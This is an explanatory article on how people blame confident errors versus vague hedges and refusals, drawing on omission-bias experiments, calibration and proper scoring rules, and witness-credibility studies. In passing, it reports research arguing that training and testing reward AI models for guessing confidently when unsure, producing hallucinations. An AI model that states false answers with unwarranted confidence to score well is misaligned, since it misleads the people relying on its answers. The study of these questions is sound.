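# Blame for confident errors and for vague non-answers

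## What is a confident error, and what is a vague non-answer?

Doctors, pharmacists, forecasters, civil servants and now AI chatbots all answer factual questions, and they can fail the asker in two opposite ways. A confident error is a false answer stated without any signal that it might be false. A vague non-answer commits to nothing the asker could use or later find false. Either can leave the asker worse off. Since the 1980s, psychologists have compared how people judge causing harm with how they judge failing to prevent it. Other researchers have studied how people's judgement changes when they know they will have to defend it. Together, these two lines of research suggest that fear of blame might lead people to answer vaguely rather than risk a confident error.

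### Two questions, five ways to reply

Suppose someone asks whether an adult can take two common painkillers, paracetamol and ibuprofen, together. For most people the answer is yes. Scotland's health service says in NHS inform's *When should I take painkillers?* that patients can take both if they need to. Patient.info's *Can I take Paracetamol and Ibuprofen together?* explains that the drugs don't interfere with each other because paracetamol is processed by the liver and ibuprofen is processed mainly by the kidneys. Most exceptions involve other medicines. An NHS list printed in the Sidmouth Herald, a local newspaper, tells patients to speak to a doctor before taking ibuprofen if they also take, for example, warfarin (which prevents blood clots) or another anti-inflammatory such as naproxen.

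The evidence is also strong that human activities are the main cause of global warming since the nineteenth century, a question that divides people politically. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, called human influence on the warming unequivocal. Its best estimate was that people caused roughly all of the observed rise.

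The table gives five replies to each question. The percentages are only illustrations.

| Kind of reply | Can I take paracetamol and ibuprofen together? | Are humans the main cause of global warming? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct commitment | "Yes, you can." | "Yes, they are." |
| Confident error | "No. The two drugs react with each other." | "No. The warming is a natural cycle." |
| Calibrated answer | "Yes, I'm about 95% sure that's fine for you. The main exceptions are people on other medicines, such as warfarin. If that's you, ask a pharmacist first." | "Yes, and I'm more than 99% sure. I'm much less sure how much warming the next fifty years will bring." |
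| Hedge that would fit any question | "That depends on a number of factors, and everyone is different." | "It's a complex issue with many factors, and people see it differently." |
| Refusal | "I am unable to answer that question." | "I am unable to answer that question." |

The hedge and the refusal are both vague non-answers, but the refusal is more candid because it makes clear that the asker should look elsewhere. The refusal's wording here comes from *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which some participants saw the refusal on its own and others saw it with a reason, such as that the AI had found conflicting information. When an AI model declines to answer because it is unsure, researchers call this abstention. Models also refuse for other reasons, such as a conflict between the request and their developer's ethical rules.

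A reply is an empty hedge, not an answer, if it would hold equally well were the facts reversed. "That depends on a number of factors" would still hold if paracetamol and ibuprofen did react dangerously. An imprecise reply can still be an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an AI model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The birthday is in autumn. "Sometime in autumn" would have been less specific than any of those dates, but it would still have been an answer, because it rules out three quarters of the year and could have been false.

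The three wrong dates are hallucinations, the usual name for plausible but false statements produced by an AI model. Some hallucinations are blind guesses, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can also repeat misconceptions that are common among people. Human advisers do the same. A confident error may therefore be a bluff or an honest mistake, and the asker often cannot tell which because the words are the same either way.

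### Why a calibrated answer is not vague

An answer is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often answers given with that confidence are right. A calibrated answer seems to protect the speaker from blame in the same way a hedge does. Someone who says "I'm 90% sure" and is wrong can reply that the other 10% has to happen sometimes, and no single case can refute that.

Many answers together can show whether a stated level of confidence is accurate. Suppose a pharmacist says "I'm 90% sure" on a hundred occasions. If the figure is accurate, about 90 of those answers will be right, and chance will rarely take the count below 84. A count of 70 would show that the pharmacist was overconfident. Ten answers would be too few to tell, because a calibrated pharmacist would still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. The check is easier for AI models because a tester can ask them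 thousands of questions. Kalai and colleagues propose comparing a model's accuracy and error rates when it has to meet different levels of confidence before answering. Nobody can run such a check on "everyone is different", because that answer includes no level of confidence.

Calibration alone does not make an answer useful. On a quiz where half the statements are true, a contestant who says "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but tells the audience nothing. Statisticians deal with this by using a proper scoring rule, which grades stated probabilities so that people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The best-known one, the Brier score, is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A person who believes a statement with probability *q* but announces *p* expects a penalty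 of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². That sum is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so overstating or understating the probability raises the penalty on average. Knowledge also lowers the penalty. The contestant who always says "50%" gets 0.25 per question, while one who says "90%" and is right nine times in ten averages 0.09.

### Causing harm and letting it happen

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* begins with the philosopher James Rachels's 1975 illustration of the difference between acts and omissions. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Smith does something that causes the death, which is a commission, while Jones fails to do something that would have prevented it, which is an omission.

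Rachels thought the two men equally bad. Other philosophers disagree, and some hold that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it. Psychologists use the term omission bias for the tendency to judge harm caused by inaction less severely than equal harm caused by action, or to prefer causing harm through inaction. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, called this a bias only when intentions, knowledge and consequences were the same in both cases, because in ordinary life a person who fails to act may not have known. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, distinguish judging someone else, as when an observer excuses Jones, from choosing, as when a parent declines a vaccine for fear of causing a side effect.

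Whether a person moves their body does not settle whether they do harm or allow it. An actor can ruin a performance by staying at home, and a donor can let a child starve by phoning to cancel a payment, although philosophers dispute how to classify both examples. Similarly, someone who gives an empty hedge does speak, but the hedge still counts as an omission if it only failed to prevent the harm rather than causing it.

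### Wrongness, blame, cause, punishment and dissatisfaction

Studies of how people react to failure don't all measure the same thing. Two pharmacy assistants might each tell a customer "Yes, take both" without asking about other medicines. One customer is fine, but the other takes warfarin and has a serious bleed. For the second customer, advice that is right for most people was a confident error.

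Moral wrongness concerns the act, and Cushman (2008) found in *Crime and punishment* that participants judged it chiefly by what a person had wanted and believed. By that standard the two assistants did equally wrong, since they knew and intended the same things. Blame means holding someone responsible for a bad outcome and condemning them for it. It depends more on how things turned out, so the second assistant can expect more blame for the same three words. In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which identical reckless acts drew more blame when the harm was severe, partly because observers who see a bad result infer that the person was careless.

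Blame also depends on more information than judging an act wrong does. According to *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), people usually consider whether a person caused an event and then whether the person meant to. If the event was unintentional, they consider whether the person could and should have prevented it. An assistant who could have prevented a bleed by asking one question is therefore open to blame, even though nobody suspects malice.

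Causal responsibility is narrower, because it concerns only whether the person's conduct contributed to the outcome. It carries no condemnation, but according to Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), blame requires an agent who caused the event. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between acting and omitting affects moral judgement mainly because people see the one who acts as more of a cause. If the second assistant had said only that everyone is different, and the customer had then taken both drugs, observers would have had to decide whether the reply caused anything.

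Punishment is the penalty that people think someone deserves or are willing to impose. Researchers have measured it by fines, by jail sentences and, in one experiment that Malle lists, by having participants mix hot chili powder into another person's drink. More severe harm can raise the penalty even after researchers control for how negligent the offender seemed.

Dissatisfaction is a judgment of the service and doesn't require harm. Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction by asking "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?" on a scale from 1 to 5, and asked about accuracy separately. A user can give a refusal the lowest mark without blaming anyone. A user can also be satisfied when someone deserves blame, as the customer on warfarin may have been when leaving the pharmacy.

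The boundaries are less clear in practice. Malle reports studies in which participants gave almost the same ratings whether the question used the word "wrong", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and suspects that asking about completed acts on identical scales contributed to this. The labels in a paper can also mislead. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) used 313 participants to repeat an experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron. They measured "responsibility" by asking how many dollars the victim should receive in compensation, and "causality" by asking whether the wrongdoer had understood what the behaviour would do, which is closer to a question about knowledge.

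Papers of this kind usually report the size of a difference as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread around the average. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Jamison and colleagues found a *d* of about 0.45 when they compared the immorality of commissions and omissions. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means that roughly two thirds of the people who judged the commission were harsher than the average person who judged the omission.

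### The claim in three steps

The suspicion that blame makes answerers vague combines three claims:

1. People blame harmful commissions more than equally harmful omissions.
2. People treat a confident error as a commission and a vague non-answer as an omission.
3. Answerers who expect blame therefore become vague.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. In the best-known omission experiments, the wrongdoer wants the harm to happen, but an adviser who gets a fact wrong usually does not want to cause harm. Without malice, the asymmetry in blame might shrink or vanish.

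Listeners might also see a dodge as an act rather than an omission. A patient whose doctor evades a plain question may regard the evasion as a deliberate act. Even if listeners agree that the dodge was an omission, they may blame the speaker no less for it when the speaker had a duty to answer, just as people don't excuse parents who fail to feed their children because the failure was an omission.

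The third claim concerns accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgements to others, with consequences. Accountable people may check their facts more carefully and still commit themselves just as firmly. Much could depend on whether others judge how they reached a conclusion (process accountability) or whether it proved right (outcome accountability). Answers can also grow milder without any wish to avoid blame. In the dilution effect, irrelevant information pulls a prediction towards the average, and someone who anxiously considers every detail may take in a lot of irrelevant information. AI models can face the opposite pressure. Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing reward a model for guessing when it is unsure.

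Vagueness among advisers would not prove that listeners blame confident errors more than vague answers, because advisers may expect blame that their listeners would not give.

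## Do people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful omissions?

In most experiments, people on average judge someone who does harm more harshly than someone who knowingly lets the same harm happen. Some do so even after agreeing that both people wanted the same thing. The difference is moderate, and many participants see none. It shrinks when the person who did nothing had a duty to act, which matters for advisers because answering questions is often their job.

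Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 21 samples from 13 articles. They estimated an average difference of 0.45 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's *d*, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be anywhere from very small to fairly large. The asymmetry was stronger in judgements of morality and blame than in people's own decisions. They also found some signs of publication bias (journals publishing positive results more readily than null ones), which would make the 0.45 estimate too high.

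The asymmetry extends beyond violence. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012) asked participants to rate the wrongness of twelve offences, including some involving sex, food, property and group loyalty. Participants rated the omission as less wrong than the action in all twelve.

### A salad dressing and a car accident

Much of this research goes back to two stories that Spranca and colleagues gave to 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania.

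In one, John West, the best player at a local tennis club, reaches the final of a tournament against the professional Ivan Lendl. The winner will get $20,000 and the loser $10,000. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. He hopes that a stomach ache will keep Ivan awake. The story then has several endings:

- John recommends the house dressing before Ivan has chosen, and Ivan orders it.
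- Ivan orders the house dressing unprompted. John says nothing, although he knows that a warning would change Ivan's mind.
- Ivan orders Italian dressing, and John talks him into switching.

Ivan falls ill each time and John wins the match. In three further endings the trick fails and Ivan wins anyway.

In the other story, Ellen sees a car accident in her small town. Lyle, a neighbour, caused it by driving through a stop sign, but the police can't tell this from the damage. Ellen doesn't want Lyle punished, so she either tells the police that the other driver, a visitor named Peter, failed to stop, or tells them nothing. The police fine Peter in some endings and Lyle in others.

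The students scored each ending from 0 (not immoral) to −100 (as immoral as possible in that situation) and wrote down their reasons. Thirty-seven of the 57 (65%) scored John's silence as less bad than either recommendation, and one scored it as worse. For Ellen, 39 (68%) scored silence as less bad than lying, and none scored it as worse. Among the students who drew a distinction, the gap averaged about 28 points and ranged from 1 to 70. When they imagined sitting on a jury after Ivan sued, 34 wanted John to pay more for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet, and 14 wanted him to pay the same.

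Both stories are about speech. John gives bad advice or withholds a warning, and Ellen gives a false answer or none. This makes the experiment closer to an adviser's situation than most research on omissions, which tends to involve poison, runaway trains or disease. Several students wrote that lying was wrong but did not count deliberately misleading others through silence as lying. One excused Ellen's silence by saying that "keeping your mouth shut seems to be the norm".

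Unlike an adviser who makes an honest mistake, though, John and Ellen know the truth and want someone to suffer.

Spranca and colleagues did more to separate the act from the motive in a second experiment, with 36 participants. John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Ellen is about to lie when she hears one policeman blame Peter and the other agree. In each story, 33 participants said that the intention was the same whether or not the person spoke. Of those, ten still thought John worse for speaking, five thought Ellen worse, and nobody thought silence worse. Overall, 12 out of 35 participants drew a distinction in at least one story, about a third, compared with about two thirds in the first experiment. Equal intentions may explain part of the drop, but the researchers had also stopped telling participants how the story ended and changed the wording of the question.

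A third experiment used a scenario with no villain, in which Sam, a mechanic, sees a train rolling towards some workers and can switch it to another track. Of the 32 participants who gave usable answers, nine ranked Sam lower for diverting the train away from three men and towards two than for leaving it on course for two, while ten ranked him higher for diverting it. Some people therefore judge a person more harshly for intervening, even when the intervention reduces the danger.

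A fourth experiment asked 48 people about a medical decision. An infection has a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a procedure prevents that damage but has a 15% chance of causing it. In 13% of comparisons, participants rated doing nothing above the safer procedure. With the two percentages swapped, they favoured the riskier procedure in only 2% of comparisons. One participant who preferred to do nothing explained that "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". The preference for omission was real but uncommon, since most people chose the lower risk.

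The cases of Sam and the doctor show that the asymmetry doesn't require malice, but both people know what might happen. No one in these experiments causes harm by sincerely stating something false, so the results apply to honest errors only by analogy.

### Repeating the experiment with 313 people

Spranca and colleagues showed every participant all the endings side by side, so that everyone could see that John's aims were the same in each. Critics suspected that this layout contributed to the result, since people who have to score two endings may look for a reason to score them differently.

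Jamison and colleagues therefore gave each of their 313 American online participants only one ending of each story. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. Participants had to answer five comprehension questions correctly before rating anyone.

Participants still rated the commission as more immoral than the omission, with a *d* of 0.45 for the tennis player and 0.47 for the eyewitness. For compensation, the measure of responsibility, the effects were 0.53 and 0.40. The immorality effects are well below the 1.21 and 1.46 that Jamison and colleagues got by converting the 1991 results to the same scale. The conversion is rough because the two experiments had different designs, but it suggests that people distinguish acts from omissions much more sharply when they see both together.

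Participants condemned harmful silence somewhat less than harmful speech, but they still condemned it heavily. When John's trick worked, they rated his immorality at about 78 out of 100 if he had recommended the dressing and 64 if he had kept quiet. When the police fined Peter, Ellen got 80 for lying and 73 for saying nothing. Silence lowered Ellen's rating more when it did no harm. When the police fined Lyle, the driver who deserved it, she got 75 for lying and 57 for silence. Jamison and colleagues regard this interaction as very weak, and nothing similar appeared in the tennis story.

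Participants also judged John more harshly for talking Ivan out of a safe choice than for making a recommendation before Ivan had chosen (*d* = 0.28). They judged the late recommendation worse than silence by 0.60 and the early one by 0.30. This may be because the late recommendation more obviously changed what Ivan was going to do. If the same holds for honest advice, people would blame an adviser more for overturning a correct belief than for misleading someone who had no view.

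Participants attributed slightly more regret to John and Ellen when they stayed silent than when they acted (*d* = 0.18 and 0.26, of which only the second was statistically significant). Jamison and colleagues had predicted the opposite, in line with the long-established finding that people expect more regret after an action than after an inaction. In the classic example, two investors lose the same amount, and people think the one who switched shares will feel worse than the one who kept them. Perhaps participants imagined a schemer who regretted not having done more to win. Or perhaps, having condemned the person who acted, they assumed that this person felt no remorse.

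### Punishing people with real money

Condemning someone on a questionnaire costs nothing, so Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) tested what people would do when punishment cost them something, in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*. They had 210 people play a game in groups of five at Monash University's economics laboratory in Australia. Groups stayed the same for 12 or 15 rounds, but players changed roles at random, and the researchers paid them for one round.

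In one version of the game, a player could press a red button to gain 40 units of the game's currency and take 120 units from a victim. Either of two other players could then undo the victim's loss by pressing a green button. This cost 40 units, which they shared if both pressed. The fifth player, a bystander, could propose fines for the player who pressed red and for those who had not pressed green. The fines took effect if the victim agreed, and the bystander and the victim together paid one unit for every three units of fines. In the other version, two players had red buttons and one had a green button. The harm occurred only if both red players pressed and the green player did not.

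This design avoids a problem with stories, where changing an act into an omission may change other things too. Here the same loss always resulted from one person's act together with another's omission, and the bystander judged both at once. In a second study, 138 people played in groups of six with two red buttons and two green ones. The table shows what bystanders proposed after the victim lost money.

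| Bystander's proposal | One act, two omissions | Two acts, one omission | Two acts, two omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish only those who acted | 15% | 11% | 28% |
| Punish only those who failed to help | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Punish both | 35% | 36% | 33% |
| Punish neither | 45% | 48% | 34% |

Bystanders proposed punishing both the act and the omission more often than they proposed punishing the act alone. When they proposed punishing only one, it was usually the act. In the first study, 110 people had the chance to punish both kinds of conduct and proposed some punishment, and 86 of them proposed punishing an omitter at least once. Handfield and colleagues had expected far fewer to do so.

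How people punished was related to what they thought was fair. After playing, participants rated how fair it would be to punish someone for pressing red and for not pressing green. About half (51%) thought it fairer to punish the act, 30% thought the two equally fair, and 19% thought it fairer to punish the omission. The researchers estimated that someone who saw the greatest possible difference in fairness would spend 2.6 units more on punishing an act than an omission, while someone who saw no difference would spend 0.6 units more. Because participants gave their ratings after the punishment rounds, some may have adjusted them to match what they had done.

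Handfield and colleagues also tested whether people punish acts more because it takes less effort. When someone drops litter on a beach, there is one litterer and perhaps fifty people who failed to pick it up, so a community saves effort by punishing the litterer. If this explained the asymmetry, bystanders should have switched to punishing the omission when two people had acted and only one had failed to help. Bystanders spent about 0.6 units less on punishing a person when someone else had acted, or failed to act, in the same way, but this reduction was only about half the extra amount they spent on punishing acts.

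### Four explanations

One explanation is that people see an act as more of a cause than an omission. Cushman and Young illustrate this with a case where nobody does anything wrong. John rolls a ball towards some pins, while Jane stands by and lets a ball roll. People may hold John more responsible for the fallen pins. Cushman and Young argue that moral judgement builds on such everyday views of causes and intentions.

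The participants' own explanations fit this account. In the 1991 experiment, 26 students judged John's silence less harshly and gave clear answers about causation. Of these, 22 said that he had caused less by keeping quiet and that this justified the difference. Most of the students who saw no moral difference also saw no causal difference.

People also seem to consider whether the harm would have happened if the person had not been there. Spranca and colleagues had 27 participants imagine being a soldier who wants to avoid receiving an order for a difficult mission. In one ending, the antenna already points the wrong way and the soldier leaves it alone. In another, the soldier happens to be standing in front of the antenna and does not move. Both are omissions, but 14 participants rated standing in the way worse and none rated it better. People might therefore blame a silent adviser less,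 since an asker who gets no answer is often no worse off than if the adviser had been absent.

The asymmetry could also be weaker for advice because advice usually does harm only if the listener acts on it. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated an experiment in which an official unfairly stops a patient from getting the next available liver. Participants judged the official more harshly for lowering the patient's priority than for raising everyone else's, although the patient lost the liver either way. Ziano and colleagues note that Royzman and Baron, who ran the original experiment, had also found less omission bias when the harm was indirect.

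Some evidence counts against causation as the main explanation. In their second study, Handfield and colleagues asked participants how strongly they agreed that each kind of conduct was one of the causes of the victim's loss. Average agreement was 5.3 out of 7 for pressing red and 4.4 for not pressing green. But participants who saw a larger causal difference were not measurably more inclined to punish acts more heavily than omissions. With only 23 groups, the study was too small to rule out a connection.

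Another explanation is that people read more intention into an act. Doing something usually takes a decision, whereas a person may do nothing because they are distracted, confused or undecided. Jamison and colleagues found that participants rated the commissions as more intentional (*d* = 0.28 for John and 0.58 for Ellen), even though both stories described what the person was thinking. Some of the extra blame for acts may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about motives. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a third of the participants in the 1991 follow-up drew a moral distinction after agreeing that the intentions were equal. A listener who accepts that an adviser's false answer was sincere has no bad intention to infer from it, so this source of extra blame should not apply.

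Social norms are another possible explanation. Most societies have more rules against doing harm than rules requiring people to prevent it. The law forbids theft, for example, but does not require passers-by to repay the victim. A person who does harm is therefore more likely to have broken a rule, and people punish rule-breaking. Norms can also change how people see causes. Handfield and colleagues describe research in which two people each take pens from a cup, but only one is breaking a rule. When the pens run out, people see the rule-breaker as more of a cause of the shortage, although both did the same thing.

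The remaining explanation is that condemning an omission is riskier for the accuser, who may be unable to convince anyone else that it was deliberate. An air traffic controller who tells a pilot that the way is clear leaves a recording. If the controller says nothing and two planes collide, investigators may struggle to tell whether the controller chose to stay silent or had fainted.

DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011) tested this in *The omission effect in moral cognition* by separating evidence of a choice from causation of the harm. Some wrongdoers in their experiments could have rescued a victim but instead pressed a button to opt out. The button plainly had no effect on the victim, but pressing it proved that the person had made a choice. Participants judged these wrongdoers as harshly as those who had directly caused a death. People seem to judge omissions more leniently only when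 there is little evidence that someone chose them.

### Choosing to do nothing when others can punish

If onlookers are lenient towards omissions, people who expect to be judged have a reason to prefer omissions to actions. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, looked for this preference in an online game with 225 participants. One player, the owner, had a dollar. Another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 cents or 90 cents of it. If the time ran out, a computer program destroyed 15 cents and gave the taker the other 85, leaving the owner with nothing. Letting the time run out was worse for both players than taking 90 cents.

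When nobody could punish them, 28% of takers let the time run out. That share rose to 51% when a third player could deduct up to 30 cents from the taker's money. In a second experiment with 186 people, where takers could also split the dollar equally, the share rose from 21% without possible punishment to 49% with it.

The tactic reduced the punishment. Third players deducted an average of about 14 cents from takers who let the time run out and 21 cents from those who took 90 cents. In the second experiment, they deducted 16 and 24 cents. After these deductions, takers who let the time run out ended up with one to three cents more than those who took 90 cents, but their choice cost the owner the last ten cents.

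DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban then ran versions in which takers could reach the 85-cent outcome only by choosing it. Few did, and the threat of punishment made no reliable difference. Third players also punished this choice more heavily than taking 90 cents. The outcome was the same as before, so their earlier leniency had depended on how the taker reached it.

Owners distinguished less than onlookers did between taking money and letting the time run out. In the first experiment, onlookers (the third players) rated wrongness on a scale from 1 to 7, giving an average of 4.3 for letting the time run out and 5.5 for taking 90 cents. Owners gave 4.4 and 4.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that victims look more at what they lost than at how they lost it. If so, someone whose adviser failed them might be less forgiving of silence than a colleague, a regulator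 or a jury would be.

DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban conclude that choosing omissions is a strategy for escaping condemnation, not a bias. Jonathan Baron, one of the researchers behind the 1991 experiments, disputed this in a blog post, *Is the act-omission distinction strategic?* (2011). A timer can run out because a player is inattentive or undecided, so third players may have been excusing what looked like an accident. DeScioli and his colleagues never checked whether people saw the two choices as equally intentional. Baron also pointed out that omission bias appears in vaccination decisions, even though parents are more likely to get in trouble for refusing a vaccine than for accepting it. A wish to avoid punishment could explain why takers choose omissions, but not why onlookers punish omissions less.

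Baron's objection weakens the experiment as evidence about pure omissions, but has less effect on its relevance to advisers, who may also want to hide what they intended or whether they made a decision at all. When they could be punished, takers more often chose the option that was harder to blame them for, even though it left less money for everyone.

### Objections to the vaccination studies and to the word "bias"

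The most disputed evidence comes from a vaccination study that Ritov and Baron published in 1990. Baron and Ritov (1994) describe it in *Reference points and omission bias*. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. The researchers asked for the highest vaccine death rate at which participants would still vaccinate. A parent who cared only about the child's survival should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants stopped well short of 9 in 10,000, accepting about 5 on average, and some would accept no risk at all.

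Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb challenged this research in 2003 and in later papers. As Jamison and colleagues summarise their case, vaccination is too complicated and emotionally charged to be a clean test. Some people hold fixed beliefs about life and death and will not trade one risk of death against another, whichever option involves an action. Connolly and Reb also objected to asking people for a maximum acceptable death rate, which forces them into an unfamiliar calculation, when a researcher could simply ask whether they would vaccinate. They also doubted that effects found by showing people several cases together would appear when each person saw only one.

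These are good objections to the vaccination studies. Baron and Ritov themselves also report that participants became much less reluctant to vaccinate when told that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would have died of flu. Much of the reluctance may therefore have come from weighing deaths from the vaccine separately from deaths from the disease.

The objections matter less for blame. The stories about John and Ellen don't require readers to calculate risk, and Jamison and colleagues found the asymmetry when each participant saw only one ending. The vaccination dispute is also about people's own choices, not how they judge others.

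In 2016, Willemsen and Reuter raised a different objection. They argued that people judge acts and omissions differently only where a clear norm forbids the act in particular. On this view, the supposed bias is largely ordinary rule enforcement, and it looks like a preference for inaction because most rules are prohibitions. The tennis story fits this view fairly well, because a familiar rule forbids tricking people into eating something that will make them ill, but no equally familiar rule requires correcting an opponent's order. The button game partly fits too. Players had no established rules for pressing red and green buttons, which may be why so many of them punished both kinds of conduct. But they still punished acts more on average, so either they applied their everyday rules against taking other people's money or norms are not the full explanation.

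Whether the asymmetry is a bias depends on what one thinks morality requires. Spranca and colleagues held that when knowledge and motive are equal, only the intended consequences of the available options should count. John knew he could have prevented Ivan's illness with one sentence. Someone who believes that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it will reject Spranca and colleagues' standard and see no error in the students' scores.

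### When the effect shrinks or reverses

If norms drive much of the asymmetry, it should weaken when a norm requires action. Duties that come with a role are the clearest case. Handfield and colleagues cite research by Haidt and Baron (1996) showing that people condemn a harmful omission about as strongly as a harmful act when the person being judged has a role of responsibility. They add that this evidence may hold only in some cultures. Similarly, the law seldom makes a harmful omission a crime unless the person had a particular relationship to the victim, such as parent to child.

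Some of the students in the 1991 experiments reasoned from duty unprompted. One who judged Ellen's silence and her lie alike explained, "It's Ellen's duty to report the truth". Others excused John because it was Ivan's job to ask about the ingredients. In a later version of the accident story, participants compared lying when the police ask who was at fault with staying silent when the police are about to charge the wrong driver. Nine of 20 thought it relevant that the police were responsible for the mistake in the second case. These participants cared about whose job it was to get the answer right, but adding a second witness who behaved in the same way made almost no difference.

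Many advisers have a professional duty to speak up. A pharmacist who sees a dangerous combination of drugs on a prescription and says nothing has failed in a duty that another customer who noticed it would not have. Leniency towards omissions should therefore be weakest for the professionals people consult most often, provided that listeners recognise the omission as one.

A promise can create the same kind of duty between people who have no formal role. Suppose some plants die because nobody watered them. Everyone in the world failed to water them, but if Bob had promised to, people single out his failure as the cause. Handfield and colleagues cite this example from work by Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2017). It suggests that a duty makes an omission look more like a cause, as well as less excusable, and so removes one of the main reasons for judging it leniently. An adviser who has told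 someone "Ask me before you take anything new" has made this kind of promise.

Earlier events can also make inaction the choice that needs explaining. Feldman and colleagues describe experiments by Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) in which a decision followed a loss and led to another bad outcome. The usual pattern of regret weakened, and in some cases people associated more regret with doing nothing than with acting. For example, people expect a football coach to change the team after a defeat, so fielding the same team again is the unusual decision.

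Feldman and colleagues explain the reversal by what people regard as normal in the circumstances. When conduct is unusual, people can easily imagine a different outcome, and this strengthens their reaction to a bad one. By the same reasoning, if a pharmacy customer has already come to harm because nobody mentioned a drug interaction, staying silent with the next customer would be hard to defend as ordinary caution. But Zeelenberg and colleagues measured regret, and regret and blame moved in opposite directions in the stories about John and Ellen, so a reversal in regret is weak evidence for a reversal in blame.

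## How do listeners judge an adviser who was wrong, hedged or dodged the question?

The experiments on omissions apply to advisers only if listeners treat a vague non-answer as an omission. They may not, because a vague reply is itself an action and an adviser often has a duty to answer.

### Is a vague reply an omission?

Suppose a customer who takes warfarin asks a pharmacist whether ibuprofen is safe, and the pharmacist replies, "Everyone is different." This reply doesn't commit the pharmacist to an answer. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, describe commitment as an invitation to trust. A speaker who asserts something risks their reputation on its being true, and listeners are more willing to accept it because of that risk. Someone who says "I suppose so" risks much less, and someone who only implies something can later deny having meant it.

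If the customer learned nothing from the reply, took the ibuprofen anyway and had a bleed, the reply was an omission. The omission experiments predict that people would blame this pharmacist less than a colleague who said "Yes, it's safe." But if the customer took "Everyone is different" to mean that there was no particular danger, the reply helped cause the bleed, and the pharmacist should expect blame closer to the colleague's.

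Listeners might not be very lenient toward a vague reply, even if it is clearly an omission. Silence can come from distraction, but a vague reply shows that the adviser heard the question and chose those words. It resembles the opt-out button in DeScioli and his colleagues' experiments, although it is weaker evidence of a choice because the adviser may not know the answer.

The duty to answer probably matters more. Answering questions about medicines is part of a pharmacist's work, so a pharmacist should gain little by being vague. The duty also requires checking first, so it gives no extra protection to the colleague who said "Yes". It doesn't require a pharmacist to know everything, but a customer can reasonably expect either an answer or a plain "I don't know, ask your doctor." An empty hedge provides neither, so listeners should judge it more harshly than an honest admission of ignorance.

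If blame depends on how firmly an adviser invites listeners to rely on a claim, they should forgive "I think it's safe, but I'm not sure" more readily than "It's safe" when both turn out wrong. If it depends on whether the adviser gave wrong advice or merely omitted something, they should judge the two alike, because both statements are acts and can lead to the same bleed. Several teams have tested this, mostly by asking how credible or trustworthy the speaker seems. Those ratings don't quite measure blame, because a listener can stop believing an adviser without condemning them.

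### Two witnesses make the same mistake

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) studied courtroom testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In their second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and the other uncertainly. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about a side issue, what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain witness's account of the accident more credible.

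The researchers think listeners judge how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. Listeners start by assuming that a confident speaker has good grounds. A confident error weakens that assumption for everything else the speaker said, but an error the speaker had flagged as doubtful does not. Young children don't seem to make this inference. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds used confidence and accuracy as separate clues, but only adults marked down speakers whose confidence didn't match their accuracy.

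MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) ran two more experiments on opposing witnesses and concluded that credibility depends on whether a speaker's belief was justified. Pozzi and Mazzarella repeated the key test online with 108 adults and ran a reversed version with another 109. Participants read statements from two men who disagreed about which car was at fault but identified the same passenger. One man was sure of the identification. The other was sure about the accident and the weather but not about the passenger. Participants rated each man's credibility from 1 to 6 and said whose statement they believed. They did this three times, as they learned more.

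| What participants had learned | Confident witness's credibility | Unconfident witness's credibility | Share who believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| Only the two statements | 4.4 | 3.8 | 63% |
| Both named the wrong passenger | 2.7 | 4.1 | 22% |
| The passenger had an identical twin | 4.1 | 3.9 | 63% |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Only the two statements | 4.4 | 4.0 | 65% |
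| Both named the right passenger | 4.8 | 4.1 | 74% |
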